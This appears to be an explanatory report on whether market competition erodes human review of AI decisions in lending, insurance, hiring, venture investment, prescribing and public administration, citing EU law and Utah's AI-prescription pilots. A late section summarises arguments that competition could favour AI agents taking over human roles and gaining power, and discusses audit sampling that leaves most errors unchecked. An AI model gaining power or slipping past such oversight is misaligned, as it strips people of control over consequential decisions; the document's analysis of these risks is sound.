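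The lender with 1,000 borderline files, for example, gains $10,000 a year by using its new model and its reviewer instead of its old model alone. If a law required a person to approve every file, a rival with the same model could pay someone $2 a file to sign whatever the model recommends, and gain $30,000. Both lenders would obey the law, but the one that reviewed its files properly would gain $20,000 less. To remove that difference, the law would have to require a quality of review that the rival couldn't avoid.

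Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. It binds every lender and insurer that handles the data of people in the EU. A firm may still fully automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the customer, if the customer explicitly consents, or if another law authorises it. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the customer ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the article to let firms rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

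A lender can therefore let the model decide and have its reviewers check only the decisions that customers contest. Most of these will be refusals, and the lender has a strong reason to reverse few of them because a default costs far more than a good loan earns.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for firms to avoid Article 22 by having a person follow a score. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities also say that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change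 the decision. Review by someone who never overrides the model is therefore weak evidence that a person decided. But a firm that can't show human involvement may still rely on one of Article 22's exceptions and offer human review on request.

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, adds a duty to design some systems for human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that a system with several uses counts as high-risk if any of those uses is high-risk. The lending and insurance entries don't cover car insurance, home insurance or loans to companies,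 so they exclude most of the markets in which economists have measured adverse selection between firms.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the oversight duty, which requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

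Neither article requires a person to check every loan or policy, or sets a minimum number of overrides. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but there is no such requirement for credit or insurance.

A reviewer who never overrides a lender's model could therefore satisfy the oversight duty, provided that she is able to override it. She may agree with every recommendation because the model is better than she is, or because she has 30 seconds per file and her manager penalises disagreement. The second case would be hard to defend as effective oversight, but the override rate would be zero in both. A regulator could tell them apart by adding files with known mistakes to her queue and checking whether she catches them.

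Under amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, these duties do not apply to credit scoring or to life and health insurance until 2 December 2027. The GDPR remains in force alongside the amended act. Most of the technical standards that would help firms comply are still unfinished. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

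The duties will also bind competitors unequally at first. A private firm's system in use before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender that introduces a more accurate model in 2028 will therefore have to meet the oversight requirements, while a rival that keeps its 2026 model will not. The new model may still be worth adopting, but the exemption gives firms a reason to install new systems before the deadline and avoid major changes afterwards.

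American states regulate insurance separately, so a state's rules bind only the insurers that sell there. A 2021 Colorado law restricts insurers' use of outside consumer data and predictive models that discriminate unfairly, and requires insurers to test for such discrimination. It does not require a person to approve each price. California goes further for health insurers' treatment decisions. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, even if the insurer uses AI to review the request. The law applies to all health insurers in the state, but it governs what they pay for after a patient joins, not how they predict her costs or set her premium.

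## Where the same pressure would act against human review

A lender with an inaccurate reviewer can lose its good borrowers to a better-informed rival. A judge who is just as inaccurate doesn't lose the safest defendants to another court. Before applying the lesson of lending and insurance to other decisions, it helps to spell out what the mechanism needs:

1. Rivals judge the same cases.
2. A case is worth about the same to each of them.
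3. The applicant takes the best offer.
4. The decider pays for its own errors.
5. Deciders can refuse a case or set different terms for it.
6. Human review makes decisions less accurate, or delays the offer.

If a town has only one bank, no rival can take its good borrowers. The bank still loses money on its mistakes, but no better-informed rival makes those mistakes more expensive. A refusal elsewhere also means little when a case is worth different amounts to different decision-makers. For example, a school that wants a music teacher learns almost nothing from an orchestra's rejection of the applicant.

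A less accurate firm is safer when applicants don't compare offers, as conventional car insurers were safer from MetroMile because drivers were reluctant to switch. A decision-maker that doesn't bear the losses from its errors can ignore a worsening mix of cases. For example, a mortgage broker who earns a fee on each loan and passes it to an investor loses nothing when the borrower defaults, at least until the investor stops buying. A firm that has to accept everyone on the same terms can't use a better forecast to pick its customers, although it may still choose where to advertise.

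The first five conditions make inaccuracy expensive, whether a person or a model causes it. Only the sixth turns that pressure against human review.

Delay worsens the applicant pool only if good applicants leave faster than bad ones. Suppose a lender has 900 good applicants and 100 bad ones, and takes two days to review them. If 30% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones accept another offer in the meantime, the share of bad applicants rises from 10% to 12.5%.

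The table gives a rough judgment of how far the first five conditions hold elsewhere.

| Decision | Rivals judge the same cases | Similar value to each | Applicant takes the best offer | Decider pays for its errors | Can refuse or set terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer lending | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring | Yes | Partly | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Venture investment | Often | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
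| Diagnosis and prescribing | Sometimes | Partly | Rarely | Partly, through liability | Can refuse |
| Health insurers' approval of treatment | No | No | No | Mainly for wrong approvals | Can refuse |
| Courts and welfare offices | No | No | No | Rarely | Only as the law allows |

### Hiring

Hiring is the most like lending of these decisions. *Recruiting Talent* (Board, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Sadzik, 2026) models a labour market in which some employers are better than others at testing applicants, and the employer that pays the most chooses first. The others choose from the applicants who are left.

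Suppose 1,000 people apply for work and 300 of them are talented. Employers A and B each hire 200. Both employers' tests pass every talented applicant, but A's test rejects 80% of the others and B's rejects only 50%, and their mistakes are independent. If B chose first, 46% of its recruits would be talented. If A pays more and chooses first, it hires 136 talented people and leaves 164 among the remaining 800 applicants. Only 34% of B's recruits are then talented, even with the same test. With a test as good as A's, B could raise that to 56%.

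When talent is scarce, the employers with better tests pay more in the model, because a good test is most useful on a pool that still contains plenty of talent. They therefore choose first, and the two employers hire 204 talented people between them, instead of the 220 they would hire if B chose first.

So an employer has a competitive reason to screen well, but Board and colleagues attribute good screening largely to an employer's staff. In the later part of their model, talented employees are better at recognising or recommending other talented people. Employers with weaker staff could catch up by paying more, but it wouldn't be profitable, so the differences persist. They cite a 2001 survey in which 41% of employers named interviews as their most important source of information about applicants, 25% named personal contacts and 3% named the application itself. An employer that replaced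 interviews with a predictive model based on applications could therefore know less about applicants than its rivals do.

People also make poor use of what they learn. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compared algorithms with one firm's recruiters. Conventional machine learning raised the share of selected applicants whom the firm went on to hire but reduced diversity, while a different design improved both hiring share and diversity. The paper also reports that the recruiters had been choosing weaker candidates over stronger ones from the same demographic groups. These results support using an algorithm to screen applicants, but there is still little evidence about how a whole labour market changes when many employers do so.

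However, employers often buy the same tool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models employers that hire in random order and can use either a shared algorithm or their own less accurate evaluators. In an example with invented numbers, two such employers each have one vacancy, and one of the three applicants is far better than the others. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, and each employer's own staff do so 60% of the time. Otherwise, she is equally likely to be ranked second or third. The table shows an employer's chance of hiring her.

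| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own staff | 44% | 40.5% |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

An employer that keeps relying on its staff becomes less likely to hire the best applicant once its rival adopts the algorithm. Each employer does better by adopting it, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the best applicant, compared with 44% when neither does. If the first employer follows the algorithm and picks the wrong person, the second has only a 50% chance of finding the best applicant with the same ranking, compared with 70% if it relies on its own staff.

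Here competition pushes both employers to stop using human judgment even though both would be better off keeping it. The result depends on a small gap in accuracy between the two methods and on employers having to choose one. An employer whose staff interview the people at the top of the algorithm's ranking might do better than one using either method alone.

Shared scores also lead employers to pursue the same few people, since they all see the same ranking. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) suggests that an employer may gain by avoiding the top candidates when it expects heavy competition for them. The employer's problem is then competition for the same people, rather than rivals who know more about them.

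Applicants' choices can also reward accuracy. In the model in *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (Hancart, 2025), candidates know how good they are and can apply to only one of two firms. Strong candidates prefer the more accurate test because it is more likely to identify them as strong, so a firm with careless reviewers would attract weaker applicants even if no other firm had rejected them. In the basic version, competition also makes the tests too easy, so firms learn precisely who is unsuitable but little about who is best. When places are limited or firms compete on wages, they choose difficult tests instead.

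A rejection counts more against a worker when other employers know about it, because a worker whom a top firm interviewed but did not hire looks like a bad risk to everyone else. Ely and Siegel (2013), in *Adverse selection and unraveling in common-value labor markets*, found that many firms may interview and hire when interviews are private, but when firms can see who has interviewed a worker, adverse selection becomes so severe that only the highest-ranked firm takes part. Employers usually can't see one another's interviews, which protects firms with weaker screening.

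Adverse selection is probably weaker in hiring than in lending, because someone who performs poorly at one company may do well at another. The number of applications gives employers a more immediate reason to automate. About three quarters of American employers used automated screening tools by 2021, and 45% of applications for an online job posting arrive within 48 hours, according to research cited in these papers. Vacancies still stay open for more than 40 days on average, so an employer that screens faster could reach good candidates before its rivals.

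### Venture investment

Several investors may examine the same start-up, so the one that offers the highest valuation faces a winner's curse. Existing investors often know more than newcomers, so if they decline to put in more money, the company is probably a worse prospect than its accounts suggest.

Yet this gives investment firms little reason to remove human reviewers. A lender can test a model on thousands of loans that end within a few years, while a venture firm makes few investments and may wait a decade for the results. Founders may accept a lower valuation from someone who can help them find customers, so a better forecaster doesn't automatically win the best companies. Human review is also cheap relative to the investment. If partners spend $50,000 worth of time on a $5 million investment, they add 1% to its cost, whereas a $30 review adds 6% to the cost of a $500 loan.

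Competition would favour a model that predicted a company's success better than experienced partners do. It would also favour one that merely found promising companies earlier, because a firm that takes six weeks to decide may lose the most attractive ones first. A firm could use AI to find companies earlier and still leave the final choice to its partners.

### Diagnosis and prescribing

A clinic that diagnoses badly harms its patients, but it doesn't necessarily attract patients who cost it more. It usually earns a fee for the visit whether or not the diagnosis is right. Doctors' time is expensive and patients don't like waiting, so cost and speed are stronger pressures against human review than adverse selection is.

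In Utah, the state decides when doctors can reduce their oversight of AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a rule for one AI product. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatment to adults who fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces. The pilot has three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

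| Stage | What doctors review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | One doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions a month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a critical failure or severe adverse event sends the system back to full human review. A lender that dropped its reviewers to save money, by contrast, would bring them back only if it expected to profit from doing so.

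An earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, has moved slowly. Doctors were still checking every case seven months after the partnership began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Including cases that only a second doctor approved raises the figure to 97%. Doctors also disagree with each other, so how hard it is to reach 95% agreement depends on how many doctors' opinions count.

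After public criticism, the state also made it harder for Doctronic to reach the next stage, which now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications instead of 250 in total. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, and it has since formed a joint working group with the AI office. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, updated about three months after the launch, recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits.

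Without these rules, the cost of doctors would discourage human review. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month. If two doctors each spent three minutes on a prescription at $2 a minute, their review would cost $12, more than two months' fees at that price. A rival that didn't use doctors could charge less, but it wouldn't leave Nolla with sicker patients. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also describes the renewal pilot as a response to a provider shortage and to cost.

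Adverse selection could still appear if people whom one app refuses try another. The app with the least accurate checks would then prescribe to more people for whom the drug is unsafe. This would hurt the company only if it had to pay for the harm. Nolla does, because the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids it to disclaim liability in its terms of service. Liability therefore makes a prescriber more like a lender and gives it a reason to keep doctors if they catch mistakes that the AI misses.

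Competition between states could weaken the rules on human review. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and its co-founder noted that Texas and Wyoming have programmes like Utah's. If companies go to the states that require the least review by doctors, a state that wants to attract them may come under pressure to loosen its requirements.

### Decisions without a rival

When a health insurer decides whether to pay for an operation, the patient is already a member and usually can't switch insurers in time. No other insurer is judging the request. The insurer also saves money when it wrongly refuses. If a reviewer correctly overrides a model's refusal of a $20,000 operation, the insurer is $20,000 worse off, unless the refusal would have led to an appeal, a lawsuit or a more expensive illness later.

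An insurer can therefore have two financial reasons to avoid careful human review, since it pays both the reviewer's salary and the claims she approves. Adverse selection indirectly adds a reason to be strict, because an insurer known for approving expensive treatment may attract people who expect to need it. But the insurer could be just as strict using doctors as using an algorithm. California's requirement that a health professional make medical refusals limits savings on reviewers' salaries, though it can't ensure that the professional has enough time.

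A court doesn't receive more dangerous defendants because the court in the next county has bought a better model. A welfare office can't attract the simplest claims by offering larger payments, since the law sets who qualifies and how much they receive. Defendants, victims, claimants and taxpayers bear most of the harm from these institutions' errors.

Budgets and backlogs, rather than competition, push these offices to reduce human review. If an office receives 10,000 claims a month and its staff can review 6,000, managers may automate the rest even if the model is less accurate than the reviewers. A government can keep human review by hiring enough reviewers, without worrying, as an insurer would, that a rival will take the easy cases and leave it with the hard ones.

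### Does competition make people unaffordable?

A much broader argument holds that competition will eventually push people out of most decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that small improvements in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and government without any system suddenly seizing control. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind those that let AI decide. Dan Hendrycks makes an evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he argues that competition among companies and armed forces would favour AI agents that take over human roles and gain power.

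Natural selection in Hendrycks's sense concerns which AI systems and organisations survive and spread, while adverse selection concerns which customers a firm gets. A firm can fail because of adverse selection, but also because its product is worse or too expensive.

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons for firms to adopt AI, none of which is adverse selection. AI can be copied and can work without rest, which lowers costs. It also lowers costs by escaping many of the taxes and rules that apply to employees. People may stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which would make future reviewers less accurate. Finally, they argue that AI will make better and faster decisions in areas such as investment and supply chains.

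Better decisions don't always create adverse selection. A retailer that forecasts demand more accurately throws away less stock, but this doesn't leave its rival with worse shoppers. Investment is different, because a trader with poor information tends to buy what better-informed traders want to sell. So most of the argument rests on cost, speed and the ordinary advantages of making fewer mistakes.

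This doesn't weaken the argument much, since cost matters in far more markets than adverse selection does, but it changes how a firm could respond. If a firm's only problem is the cost of its reviewers, it can raise its prices a little. That is riskier if its reviewers are also less accurate than a rival's model. Even then the firm may survive, as the smaller insurers did in the wildfire model, though with much less of the market.

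*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The case for removing a reviewer therefore also depends on how long that progress lasts and whether it extends to the kind of decision she makes.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects, because regulation, professional norms and inertia all slow adoption. They don't want to preserve every such obstacle, and think resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, for example, holds back progress.

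An obstacle protects human review more reliably when it slows down every competitor. A licensing rule that applies to every clinic puts none of them at a disadvantage, but when a single insurer is slow to change, its rivals have time to take its safest drivers. That inertia can still last for decades, as it did when GEICO put off telematics.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. Lenders eventually find out who defaulted, and car insurers find out who crashed, so they can test whether a reviewer or a model was right. It's much harder to check whether a prison sentence was fair. Competition will probably press hardest against human judgment where firms can measure its mistakes.

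### Checking decisions and controlling the system

People can control an AI system without approving its individual decisions. They can choose what it aims for, limit the cases it handles, and audit the results. This usually costs far less than reviewing every application. At $10 each, reviewing a million applications costs $10 million. Ten auditors paid $150,000 each cost $1.5 million, or $1.50 an application, and applicants don't have to wait for the audits.

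Adverse selection may even favour audits, because a lender that finds its model's mistakes early is harder for rivals to exploit. It is more likely to weaken managers' control over a model's aims. If a car insurer's managers tell its model to ignore where drivers live because they think that is fairer, rivals can offer lower prices to drivers in safer areas, just as they could if the insurer charged everyone a single price. The managers may need a law that binds their competitors too, since otherwise they can freely choose only aims that reduce accuracy slightly.

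Utah's acne pilot gradually replaces review of individual prescriptions with controls on the system as a whole. The AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it must refuse or refer patients who are pregnant, are under 18 or have severe acne. Outside auditors examine its records. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

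Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are wrong. A 10% sample will include one wrong prescription on average, but in about a third of months it will include none. Over three months, there is a 96% chance that doctors will review at least one, though they still have to recognise the error. Sampling can therefore reveal that the system has a problem, but nine out of ten wrong prescriptions go unchecked unless the patient reports a side effect or asks for a doctor.

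Kulveit and colleagues raise a further objection, which applies even if the audits work. They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed human labor. A caseworker can refuse to apply a cruel rule, and if enough of her colleagues refuse too, the government has to change it. If an AI system handles the cases, a few auditors may be able to report what it does, but officials no longer need hundreds of caseworkers to cooperate.
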